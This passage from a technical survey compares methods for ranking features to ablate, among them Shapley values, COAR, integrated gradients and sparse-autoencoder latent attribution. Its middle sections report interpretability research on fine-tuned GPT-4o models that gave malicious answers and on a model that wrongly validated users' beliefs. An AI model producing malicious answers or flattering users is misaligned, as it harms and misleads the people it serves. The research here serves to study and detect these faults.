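In the tests by Dhamdhere and colleagues, internal influence correlated at 0.49 with the effects of ablating single filters, compared with 0.79 for conductance. Ablating filters in order of conductance changed the network's answer after an average of 3.7 filters, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Ablating the top ten filters by internal influence changed the answer on 5 images.

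Ranking neurons by internal influence still works better than ranking them by activation. Leino and colleagues kept only selected neurons in a layer of 4,096 and tested whether the network could still recognize a given class. The intact network recognized 14% of chainsaw photos. This rose to 71% when they selected neurons by influence, but only to 21% when they selected them by mean activation. The same ordering held for the other four classes they listed. The gains over the intact network show that, for these classes, some of the discarded neurons had been pushing the network toward other answers.

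### Shapley values

Averaging over the situations in which a feature might be removed is another way to deal with backups, and it needs no path. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. For $N$ features and a performance measure $V$,

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S}\frac{V(S\cup\{j\})-V(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

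The sum covers every set $S$ of other features that could be left working, and the denominator gives each set size the same total weight. The example has only two such sets. Restoring $h_1$ raises $y$ by 1 when nothing else works and by 0 when $h_2$ already works, so the average is 0.5.

The measure $V$ can be anything computed from the ablated network, including its accuracy on one class, which makes the score unusually easy to match to the purpose of the ranking. Computing the score exactly is impractical for many features because the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimated the values by removing filters in random orders and recording the drop in $V$ at each step. They stopped each sequence once the network had almost stopped working, then concentrated further sampling on the filters that might still belong in the top 100. Even so, scoring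 the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 for overall accuracy took about 45 million forward passes by their count, or 21 hours on 100 machines.

Conductance took 19 hours on the same machines, and they described the two methods as requiring similar amounts of computation. But they computed each filter's conductance separately. Computing it for a whole layer at once would take far less computation, so the similar times reflect the implementation more than the methods.

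Shapley values took more computation but ranked the filters better, at least in their experiments. To find filters specific to one class, they excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy, scored the rest on 25 photos of the class, and tested the ablations on 25 others. For "carousel", removing the top 10 filters by Shapley value reduced accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. When conductance ranked the filters, the figures were 64% and 40%. That is 5 and 2 correct answers compared with 16 and 10, a large difference but for only one class. On four classes, Shapley values also found critical filters more effectively than leave-one-out, the size of the filter's weights or the size of its response.

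The comparison somewhat favors Shapley values, because they estimate the effect of ablation on class accuracy, which is what the experiment measured. Conductance estimates each feature's share of the output relative to a baseline image. This mismatch is a disadvantage when the goal is to remove the features a class depends on, but conductance may still be a good description of how the intact network reaches its answer.

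Randomly removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters is enough to break the network, so in most random removal orders it stops working before both members of a redundant pair are gone. Each member would then get much less credit than the 0.5 in the example.

### Regression on random ablations

Shah and colleagues' ranking method, COAR (component attribution via regression, 2024), looks for the set of feature scores that best predicts what will happen when any group of features is ablated together.

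For one image, COAR works as follows. Choose a random 5% of the network's filters, set their weights to zero, run the network and record the margin. Then restore the filters and repeat with a new random group, many thousands of times. Finally, fit a linear model to the results:

$$\text{margin after ablating } C \;\approx\; b + \sum_{j \notin C} w_j$$

Here $C$ is the ablated group, $b$ is a constant, and $w_j$ is the score of filter $j$. Least squares chooses the scores that bring the predicted margins as close as possible to the recorded ones. A filter with a positive score supports the correct answer on that image, while one with a negative score is a possible cause of the error if the network's answer is wrong. The margin can be replaced with another output, as was done with the logit for an enlarged heart in a network that reads chest X-rays.

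To test the scores, they ablated new random groups and compared the predicted outputs with the real ones. The table gives the average correlation over images or texts. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photos in ten classes. Phi-2 is a small language model, used here to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Network | Parts scored | Share ablated | Runs per example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
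| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

On ResNet-50, leave-one-out had the highest correlation of the four alternatives, at 0.34. The scores' correlation of 0.65 means they account for roughly 40% of the variation between random groups, compared with about 12% for leave-one-out.

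COAR used 100,000 forward passes per image, compared with 22,720 for leave-one-out, but it still outperformed leave-one-out with a fifth of the runs, or 20,000 passes. With fewer runs than filters, ordinary least squares no longer has a unique solution, so the fit needs an added constraint, such as a penalty on large scores.

Conductance and internal influence both had low correlations in this test, even though Dhamdhere and colleagues reported 0.79 for conductance. The two experiments tested different things. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed single filters from a working network and looked only at the top of each list. Shah and colleagues removed 1,136 random filters at once from all over the network, so the errors in many small scores added up, and filters that could back each other up were often removed together. Most debugging falls between the two, usually closer to the first. The evidence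 that COAR's scores also work for small ablations comes mainly from the edits made with them, such as the three-filter repair of the ballpoint pen photo.

### How many features to ablate at once

The share of features ablated in each run affects the scores. In the two-feature example, suppose each run ablates each feature independently with probability $p$. When $h_1$ is present, $y$ is always 1. When $h_1$ is absent, $y$ is 1 unless $h_2$ is also absent, so it averages $1-p$. The regression gives $h_1$ a score of $p$, the difference between these averages.

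When all four combinations are equally likely, $p$ is one half, which gives the 0.5 in the first table. If $p$ is 5%, as for ResNet-50, each feature would score only 0.05, so the implied effect of removing both would be 0.1, while the real effect is 1. At this setting, COAR would therefore score an isolated redundant pair almost as low as leave-one-out does.

Ablating more features per run would expose the pair more often, but it would also do more damage to the rest of the network. Shah and colleagues found that removing 15% of the filters substantially reduced the accuracy of their ResNets. Scores fitted with 10% of the filters removed predicted the effects of large ablations better than scores fitted at 5%, but were worse for small ones. It makes sense to fit the scores on groups of about the size one expects to remove, then check separately for backups.

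The limitation comes from adding up one score per feature. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (Laatu, Bal and colleagues, 2026) points out that many component-scoring methods assume additive effects, and that terms for joint effects are needed to reveal interactions. One such term would be enough for the feeder pair. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each 1 when the corresponding feature is on and 0 when it is off, then $y = s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2$ is exact in all four cases.

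ResNet-50's filters form about 258 million pairs, so nobody is likely to fit a term for each one. A shortlist of 100 suspect filters has only 4,950 pairs, and one could feasibly ablate every pair on a small set of images. Integrated gradients is a good way to make this shortlist. Gradient times activation and leave-one-out would both give the feeder pair a score of zero, so nobody would test it.

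### Finding channels that contribute together

CODEC, or contribution decomposition (March 2026), groups features before ablating them. Melander and colleagues computed integrated gradients for every channel in a layer of ResNet-50, using ten steps and the logit of the network's top-ranked class. A channel has an activation at each position in the image, so they summed its contributions over all positions. They did this for the 50,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set.

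They then kept the positive contributions and trained a sparse autoencoder on them instead of on activations. The autoencoder represents a layer's contributions on each image as a sum of a few recurring patterns, or modes. Each mode is a weighted list of channels that tend to contribute to the output together. On average across layers, the modes reproduced 85% of the variation in the contributions.

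They chose the modes for each class whose strength across images correlated best with the class label. They took the two best modes for "black widow" and ablated the 2% of channels that were most important according to these modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes was largely unaffected. When they instead kept only selected channels, the network could accurately classify only black widows.

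Grouping may also help with redundancy. If two feeder channels are active on the same photos, integrated gradients would assign contributions to both, and they would probably end up in the same mode. Ablating the mode's main channels would then remove both. Melander and colleagues didn't test this directly, but it may be one reason ablating a mode can be so effective.

Across randomly chosen classes, modes built from activations were less efficient. The effectiveness of the ablations depended on depth and improved sharply between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks. An engineer who finds no clean set of channels in an early block might have more success in a later one.

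Melander and colleagues used the same validation images to compute contributions, train the autoencoder, match modes to classes and test the ablations, and they describe no held-out split. With only 50 validation photos per class and thousands of modes to choose from in the later layers, the best match for a class could partly reflect peculiarities of those photos. This probably makes the ablations look somewhat more precise than they would on new images. The comparison with activation modes is less affected because both kinds of mode were selected and tested on the same images. Splitting each class's photos in half, as Ghorbani and Zou did, would be an easy way to resolve this.

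Results were weaker on ViT-B, an image classifier built from transformer blocks, the design that most language models use. Removing an attention or MLP layer (the two main parts of a block) reduced performance by only about 10%, because information from earlier blocks bypasses it. Ablating contribution modes still affected the target class more than others, particularly in the later blocks. But in the deeper half of the network, ablating activation modes in the running total that passes from block to block reduced performance on other classes more than on the target, apparently because some of the features most active on a class were evidence against it.

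The method needs some adjustment for debugging, because the published tests measured what a class depends on, not what causes an error. One could correlate the modes with a set of misclassified images instead of a class label. Melander and colleagues also computed contributions to the gap between the network's top two classes. The autoencoder reproduced them about equally well in the four layers they analyzed, but they did not report ablations based on these contributions.

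Computing the contributions for all 50,000 photos and 16 blocks took 4.1 hours on one graphics card, and training an autoencoder took three to seven minutes per layer. Using gradient times activation, a simpler score, reduced the 4.1 hours to 1.3. Saving 2.8 hours is little reason to use the simpler score on an image classifier of this size unless the network is audited repeatedly.

### Recent methods for language models

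Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring internal components, input features and training examples all rely on the same few techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Language-model research supports this, although it uses different names for some of the techniques.

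Activation patching is similar to leave-one-out. It uses a clean prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted prompt that doesn't. The experimenter copies one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measures the change. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this takes a lot of compute at scale because each component needs a separate forward pass, and uses two faster scores instead. One multiplies the difference between the component's two activations by a gradient averaged over several points between the prompts, much as integrated gradients does. The other, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next, and needs only one backward pass.

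Speed matters more for language models than for image classifiers. On a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, Melander and colleagues needed about 0.7 seconds to compute gradient times activation for a 128-token text and about 8 seconds for integrated gradients with ten steps. COAR's 100,000 runs per example would be impractical for most large models.

Some newer scores predict ablation effects well without running the ablations. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores how strongly each component affects later attention heads (which move information between tokens) and later MLP layers. The researchers cut those connections in Pythia, a family of open research models, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between score and damage ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 for models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is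 encouraging for ranking components within a layer, but the experiment measured damage to text prediction in general, and a component that matters little overall could still cause one type of bad completion.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares several rankings of attention heads and MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by ablating or restoring the top-ranked components and tracking the model's confidence in its answer. A simple baseline, ranking attention heads by activation magnitude, scored about 93 on both datasets on a combined measure, while a random order scored 8 and 6. That leaves little room for a better method to show an advantage. In the 2018 Inception test, by contrast, activation had a correlation of only 0.07 for single filters. The two results are compatible because a ranking can put a useful group of components near the top without predicting what any one of them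 does. The single-filter test is more demanding, and it is the kind an engineer needs when choosing one feature to ablate.

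## Ranking sparse-autoencoder features in language and vision models

A network's design fixes its neurons and filters, and a single one often responds to several unrelated things. This can make even an accurate ranking hard to act on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies other candidates. Engineers freeze the network, record one layer's activations on many inputs, and train the SAE to rebuild them. For an activation vector $h$, a typical SAE computes

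$$a_j = \max(0,\ r_j\cdot h + c_j), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j a_j u_j + b$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $u_j$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$, and $b$ is a constant vector. The vector $r_j$ and the number $c_j$ determine when the latent is active. Training penalizes both inaccurate reconstructions and large activations, so most latents are zero on any one input. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. For an aircraft classifier, Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained 8,192 latents on a layer with 768 channels.

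### The part an SAE misses

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the treatment of the error, $e = h - \hat h$, affects what an ablation measures. Suppose an engineer sets latent $j$ to zero and passes the new reconstruction on to the next layer. The network then loses the latent's contribution and the whole error at once. Adding the error back gives

$$h' = (\hat h - a_j u_j) + e = h - a_j u_j$$

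so only the latent's contribution disappears. With nothing ablated, the network runs exactly as it did before, which is why researchers add the error term, as *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains.

The SAE's reconstruction error can easily be larger than the contribution of the latent being ablated. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on image encoders. In two of the three settings, the SAEs left about 10% of the layer's variance unexplained, with an average of 223 latents active at each image position in one setting and 552 in the other. Few of those latents can individually account for 10% of the variance, so discarding the error would often change the network more than ablating one of them.

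Keeping the error has a cost, because a ranking of latents can't include evidence that the dictionary missed. At the final layer, the size of the gap is easy to calculate. If $w_k$ is the vector of weights for class $k$, the logit becomes

$$z_k = \sum_j (w_k\cdot u_j)\,a_j \;+\; w_k\cdot e \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The number $w_k\cdot u_j$ acts as the latent's weight, and $w_k\cdot e$ is the error's contribution. If $w_k\cdot e$ is large on the misclassified images, the cause may not be on the list.

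Freezing the error is exact at the layer where the ablation happens, but it may not be at later layers. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) points out that if someone follows the effect into a later layer with its own SAE, the error there also changes, and a patch that keeps its old value leaves this change out.

### A different dictionary, a different list

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different latents. Li tested whether this matters for ablation by training five SAEs in each of three settings. Li matched each of 128 latents per SAE to the latent in every other SAE with the most similar direction overall, then ablated the two separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on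 the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

Two latents with the same direction can still fail this test because they may be active on different parts of the image. Comparing what each latent adds to the layer predicted the result more accurately than comparing directions, with an error rate of at most 1.3% instead of 3.4%. An engineer who retrains an SAE should therefore rank its latents again, since the previously suspected latent may have no working equivalent in the new SAE.

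*A is for Absorption* describes latents that "absorb" a more general feature and fire in its place. For example, a dictionary might have a latent for bird feeders that doesn't fire on red feeders because a "red feeder" latent fires instead. Ablating the general latent would then have no effect on the red ones.

### What takes the place of a class

An image classifier has a logit for "hummingbird", but a language model has no logit for "misaligned". It only assigns probabilities to the next token, so the experimenter has to choose some other number to score. If a prompt has one right answer, the log-probability of that answer works well. For an answer of several tokens, it is the sum

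$$\log p(C\mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k \log p(c_k \mid \text{prompt}, c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th token of completion $C$.

A misaligned answer can be worded in countless ways, so experimenters sample completions, have a grader sort them, and score the probability of those samples. The grader's rubric defines the class. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wanting more power did not count on its own. A looser rubric would have defined a different class and perhaps changed the ranking.

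Researchers studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had learned, through extra training, to give bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance, and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ranked the 2.1 million latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how much each latent's average activation had risen during the extra training. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

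The strongest of the ten, a latent for toxic characters, ranked 10th by activation. But six ranked below 100th, one of them 573rd, so a list of the top 100 would have missed most of the latents that mattered. Ranking by activation was still a good way to narrow 2.1 million latents to 1,000. Other latents that mattered may have ranked outside the top 1,000, but nobody steered those. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

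### Latent attribution, step by step

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the activation ranking with a ranking by each latent's estimated effect on the completion. This method requires only the faulty model and pairs of completions to the same prompts, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without.

Start with one completion $C$ that shows the behaviour. Let $h_t$ be the activation vector at prompt token $t$, $\bar h$ the average activation over many prompts, and $L$ the model's loss on $C$, which is lower when $C$ is more probable. The score asks how much the loss would rise under mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average:

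$$(\Delta L)_{j,t} = L\big(h_t\cdot u_j \leftarrow \bar h\cdot u_j\big) - L\big(h_t\cdot u_j\big)$$

A positive result means latent $j$'s direction was making $C$ more likely. For simplicity, they used the projection $h_t\cdot u_j$ of the whole activation vector onto the latent's direction instead of the latent's own activation. The two can differ because other latents with similar directions also add to the projection.

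Computing this exactly would take a separate forward pass for each of about two million latents. They therefore used a first-order approximation. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_t$, the loss changes at the rate $g_t\cdot u_j$ along the latent's direction. The ablation moves the projection by $-(h_t-\bar h)\cdot u_j$, so the estimated change is

$$\delta_{j,t} = -\,(g_t\cdot u_j)\,\big((h_t-\bar h)\cdot u_j\big)$$

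One backward pass gives the score for every latent, which is then averaged over the tokens of the prompt. Subtracting the same average for the second completion, $C'$, leaves the latent's effect on $C$ relative to $C'$. This difference is then averaged over all the pairs.

The subtraction has a simple form. A language model reads from left to right, so the prompt's activations are the same whichever completion follows. Only the gradient differs. Writing $g'_t$ for the gradient with $C'$, the difference at one token is

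$$\big((g'_t-g_t)\cdot u_j\big)\,\big((h_t-\bar h)\cdot u_j\big)$$

This is the gap score from the final layer, with gradients in place of the two classes' weights. A latent for the prompt's topic makes both completions more likely, so its effects on them largely cancel.

The score can also be positive for a latent that is less active than usual, if higher activation would have made the bad completion less likely. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, looked at the latents whose activation had fallen most in the models trained on bad advice. Adding back the one with the largest fall reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when researchers subtracted them from the original model. Setting an inactive latent to zero does nothing,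 so a search that relied on zero ablation would miss bad behaviour caused by a latent's inactivity.

As with gradient times activation, the estimate can be poor if the gradient changes as the activation changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using the model's own completions. On text from another source, the score would reflect what could make the model write that text, which may have little to do with any real fault.

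### Two faults with the same top latent

The first case study used the 35 pairs from the model trained on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Both case studies steered with the top 100 latents one at a time. They subtracted each latent's direction in the faulty model to see if the behaviour became rarer, and added it in a separate, well-behaved model to see if the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the answers.

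In both case studies, they found more latents that could change the behaviour than there were among the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models, and the average effect was also larger. They expect ranking by activation difference to do even worse after broader training, because that would change many latents unrelated to the fault.

The same latent came first in both attribution rankings. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It was most active on emotionally charged political writing, and the tokens it promoted included "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, in each case more than any other latent on either list.

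The two faults may share a cause. Alternatively, the bad completions in both sets may have been more dramatic than the good ones. A latent for dramatic language would then score highly on both sets, and forcing a model to be dramatic could produce answers that fail either rubric. Repeating the ranking with pairs whose completions are equally dramatic would help distinguish between these explanations.

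The score estimates the effect of an ablation, but the causal test was steering. Ablation removes an amount that depends on the model's own activations, whereas in steering the experimenter chooses how much to add. Wang and colleagues, for example, looked for the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. The 53% is good evidence that the latent can produce misaligned answers, but it doesn't measure how many of the original 35 misaligned completions would have changed if the latent had been ablated.

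### Why correlation can't settle the effect

In October 2026, Guo, Li and Chen ran ablations of this kind in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They also proved that correlations between activations and behaviour cannot, in general, determine what an intervention will do.

Their simplest example has two coordinates that always take the same value, $h = (X, X)$, and an output that depends only on the second, $F(h) = h_2$. For instance, a feeder feature and a perch feature might always be active together in a network that uses only the perch feature. The feeder feature's activation then predicts the output perfectly, and a fitted line has a slope of 1, but changing that feature alone has no effect. If the network used only the feeder feature instead, every recorded activation and output would be the same, but increasing that feature by 1 would increase the output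 by 1. More photos of feeders with perches would not distinguish the two networks, but the gradient with respect to the feeder feature would, since it is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

The general argument works the same way. Let $V$ be the set of directions in which the observed activations vary, and let $h_0$ be one of them. Choose any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and define

$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta\cdot(h-h_0)$$

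The added term is zero on every observed input, so $F_\zeta$ and $F$ give identical data. But if an intervention changes the activations by $\bar\Delta$ on average, its average effects on $F_\zeta$ and $F$ differ by $\bar\Delta\cdot\zeta$. Unless $\bar\Delta$ lies within $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ can make the effect any number, positive or negative. In that case, the effect can't be determined from correlations, differences between class averages, or anything else calculated from the observed activations and outputs alone.

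In their experiments, more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit's length lay outside the observed directions. That figure partly reflects how they grouped the data, since each group had at most 11 prompts and so could cover at most ten directions. A larger sample would cover more directions, but features that always occur together would remain inseparable.

This is a smaller problem for anyone who has the network's weights, because they can compute the missing gradient with one backward pass. But the gradient is only the local slope. In another of their examples, an activation is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, and the output is a quarter of its square. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average. The gradient predicts a fall of 1, while a line fitted to the data correctly predicts 0.5. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which prediction is more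 accurate on real models.

### Predictions and real ablations in four models

Guo and colleagues tested four language models, each with an SAE at one layer, on tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and completing word pairs. They ablated latents one at a time, keeping the error term, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer. They compared this change with two predictions, one from the gradient on that prompt and the other from a probe, a fitted line relating the answer's log-probability to the amount of the latent's direction at the prompt's last token.

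| Model | Right sign: gradient / probe | Average error: gradient / probe | Correlation with the real effect: gradient / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% / 21% | 0.026 / 0.329 | 0.94 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% / 22% | 0.097 / 0.216 | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% / 17% | 0.082 / 0.196 | 0.57 / −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% / 35% | 0.009 / 0.308 | 0.97 / 0.42 |

The signs cover only ablations that had some effect, and the errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

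The probe's 17% to 35% is lower than a coin toss would give, mostly because the probe often predicted no change, which counted as a miss. It read only the last token, and many latents were active only on earlier ones. In a separate analysis, probes that averaged over the whole prompt largely fixed this problem, but their signs still differed from the gradient's for 16% to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the kind of average.

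The gradient predicted the sign of an ablation's effect better than its size. On the two Gemma models, its correlation with the real effect was only about 0.6, so the order within a shortlist could easily be wrong. Ablating each latent on the shortlist and measuring the effect would correct the order and takes little compute.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical measure of importance, based only on activations and outputs, ranked one latent first out of 39. Ablating that latent raised the probability to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results.

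Steering gave similar results as long as the steps were small. With steps of one standard deviation, ranking by the gradient identified the latent with the largest response per unit of steering in all 28 combinations of model and task. With steps as large as the latent's highest observed activation, it did so in 16. At five times that size, it did so in 5, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and the prediction was off by more than half of its own value for 65% to 74% of the latents chosen by the statistical measure. A mismatch between an attribution score and a strong steering test therefore doesn't show that the score was wrong about ablation.

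They also chose sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations. They also had a larger average effect in 24 of the 28 than sets chosen by the difference between class averages, the closest equivalent of class selectivity, but the two methods were almost tied on Gemma-2-2B. These experiments measured how far the right answer's probability moved in either direction, so a larger effect isn't necessarily more useful.

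### One latent or a thousand filters

Gradient scores predicted the effects of ablation poorly in the tests by Shah and colleagues, which seems to conflict with these results, but most of the difficulty came from removing 1,136 filters at the same time. Even leave-one-out, which exactly measures the effect of removing one filter, reached a correlation of only 0.34 in those tests, so a perfect gradient estimate of the leave-one-out scores could have done no better.

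A second-order expansion shows why this is harder. If ablating feature $j$ changes the activations by $\Delta_j$, the total effect is approximately

$$\sum_j g\cdot\Delta_j \;+\; \frac12\sum_j \Delta_j^{T} M \Delta_j \;+\; \sum_{j<k}\Delta_j^{T} M \Delta_k$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output and $M$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Adding up gradient scores gives the first sum and ignores the rest. For one latent, the only missing second-order term is its own curvature. Ten latents have 45 pair terms as well, and 1,136 filters have 644,680. The missing terms might partly cancel, but with so many filters there is also much more damage for later layers to respond to.

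Guo and colleagues saw this begin to happen with ten latents. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed gradient scores predicted that ablating either of two sets would raise the probability of "Italian", but ablating either one lowered it. On the same prompt, the effects of the single ablations they checked were close to the predictions. However, interactions between latents accounted for more than half of the error only on Gemma-2-9B.

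The two experiments also ablated different things. Shah and colleagues set the filters' weights to zero, which is a much larger change than subtracting one SAE latent from a layer's output. They also note that their gradient baseline only resembles attribution patching, the standard gradient method for activations. Gradient scores are a reasonable way to choose a few latents to ablate, but the effect of ablating them together must be measured directly.

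### Weak effects in an aircraft classifier

The aircraft classifier shows that a latent can look convincing but hardly matter. In June 2026, Sharma trained the SAE on the last set of features before the classifier averages over image locations. The classifier distinguished 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma picked eight latents that seemed to respond to recognizable things, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Three were so selective that the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly all came from a single aircraft family.

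For each latent, Sharma set its activation to zero on those 50 patches and measured the correct class's logit.

| Change | Average fall in the correct logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent zeroed at one location | 0.007 | 0% |
| Latent zeroed at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0% |
| Patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Patch and its neighbours blurred | 4.503 | 22% |

Zeroing a random latent had almost no effect. Even zeroing the most influential of the eight, a latent for the wings and engines of the Boeing 747, lowered the logit by only 0.237. Sharma passed the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model without adding back the reconstruction error. The baseline run also left out the error, so the error doesn't explain the results. The SAE also captured 99.8% of the variance.

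The figure of 0.007 is less surprising given that the classifier averages 49 locations immediately afterwards, so each supplies only a 49th of the result. Zeroing the latent at every location is the fairer test. Blurring changes much more, since it affects every latent that responds to that part of the image. The results fit Sharma's conclusion that the evidence is spread over many latents and locations.

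But they don't show that every latent in this classifier is weak. Sharma looked for candidates among the most active latents and chose eight for their appearance and variety, without ranking any by contribution. Activation-based rankings are still used for image classifiers. *SALVE* (2025) ranks latents by the absolute value of their average activation on a class, as a heuristic for finding consistently active ones. Ranking by contribution at Sharma's layer would take little extra work. It would mean multiplying each latent's average activation over the 49 locations by $w_k\cdot u_j$, or using a gradient if there is a nonlinear step in between.

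One can also train the dictionary directly on contributions, as Melander and colleagues did. In the intermediate layers of their image classifier, the resulting modes covered ImageNet's classes better than modes learned from activations. They also combined modes into broader groups. When they kept only the channels from dog-related modes, the network still recognized dogs, but its accuracy on all other classes fell almost to zero.

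## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

An ablated feature still needs a value because the later layers can't run without one. The worked example used zero, but the engineer could instead set the feeder feature to 0.4, its mean over all images, or to 0.8, its mean over hummingbird images.

| Logits, hummingbird / bee | Intact | Feeder at 0 | Feeder at 0.4 | Feeder at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
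| Bee at a feeder | 3.15 / 2.90 | −0.60 / 2.40 | 0.00 / 2.48 | 0.60 / 2.56 |
| Mostly hidden hummingbird, at a feeder | 2.35 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.28 | 1.30 / 0.36 |
| Mostly hidden bee, no feeder (0.1, 0, 0.1) | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.28 | 1.30 / 0.36 |
| Average over hummingbird images | 4.10 / −0.34 | 2.90 / −0.50 | 3.50 / −0.42 | 4.10 / −0.34 |

Setting the feeder feature to 0.4 still corrects the answer for the bee at the feeder, and it keeps the correct answer for the hidden hummingbird, which setting it to zero did not. Neither value carries any information about the photo. But the feature's weight is 1.3 higher for "hummingbird" than for "bee", so using 0.4 instead of zero shifts the scores for every photo 0.52 toward "hummingbird". For the hidden hummingbird, the other two features favor "bee" by only 0.10, so the shift is enough to make the answer "hummingbird".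 For the bee at the feeder, they favor "bee" by 3.00, so the answer stays "bee".

The bee photo in the third row differs from the hidden hummingbird only in the feeder feature, so after the ablation the network gives both the same output. Replacing the feature with zero gets the bee right and the hummingbird wrong, and replacing it with the mean does the reverse. The better value depends on which kind of photo is more common.

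### Which images the mean comes from

Setting the feeder feature to 0.8 leaves the average logits over hummingbird images unchanged, so an engineer who measured its importance this way would get an average effect of zero, even though the feature contributes 1.2 to the average hummingbird logit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the reference images but keeps information that is constant. The average level of feeder evidence in a class is constant within that class, so replacing the feature with its class mean preserves that average. Taking the mean over many classes, with similar numbers of images from each, largely avoids this problem.

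In hidden layers the effect doesn't vanish completely. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the feature and $a$ its activation. To first order, the average fall in the output is

$$\text{zero: } \mathbb E[g\,a] = \mathbb E[g]\,\mathbb E[a] + \operatorname{Cov}(g,a), \qquad \text{mean: } \mathbb E\big[g\,(a-\mathbb E[a])\big] = \operatorname{Cov}(g,a)$$

where both averages run over the same images. At the final layer, $g$ is a fixed weight and the covariance is zero. In the sparse-autoencoder experiments by Guo and colleagues, the covariance term was larger than the other term in 17% of estimates on Llama-3.1-8B and 52% on GPT-2, with the two Gemma models in between. So for many latents, mean ablation on the same task drops the larger part of what zero ablation measures.

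### Five replacements

| Ablation | What replaces the feature's value | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing | The feature is normally zero when its cue is absent, or the final repair will delete it |
| Mean | Its average over a reference set | Activations on varied images | The feature is rarely near zero, and a cheap constant will do |
| Resample | Its value on another input, drawn at random | Several draws per image | The feature should only take values that really occur |
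| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input without the suspected cue | Matched pairs | Pairs are easy to make, such as a photo with the feeder edited out |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's outputs least | An optimization for each feature or group | A shortlist is worth measuring carefully |

The names aren't quite standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for what the table calls counterfactual ablation, so it helps to check where each replacement came from before comparing two results.

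Counterfactual ablation also differs from the others because its replacement value depends on the input. If the feeder feature responds slightly to birds, its value on the edited photo still reflects the bird. This can help in debugging because the edit isolates the suspected cue, but it doesn't remove all the information the feature carries.

A constant also removes different amounts from different photos. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express this on one scale. For a matched pair of inputs with activations $a$ and $a'$, replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

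$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

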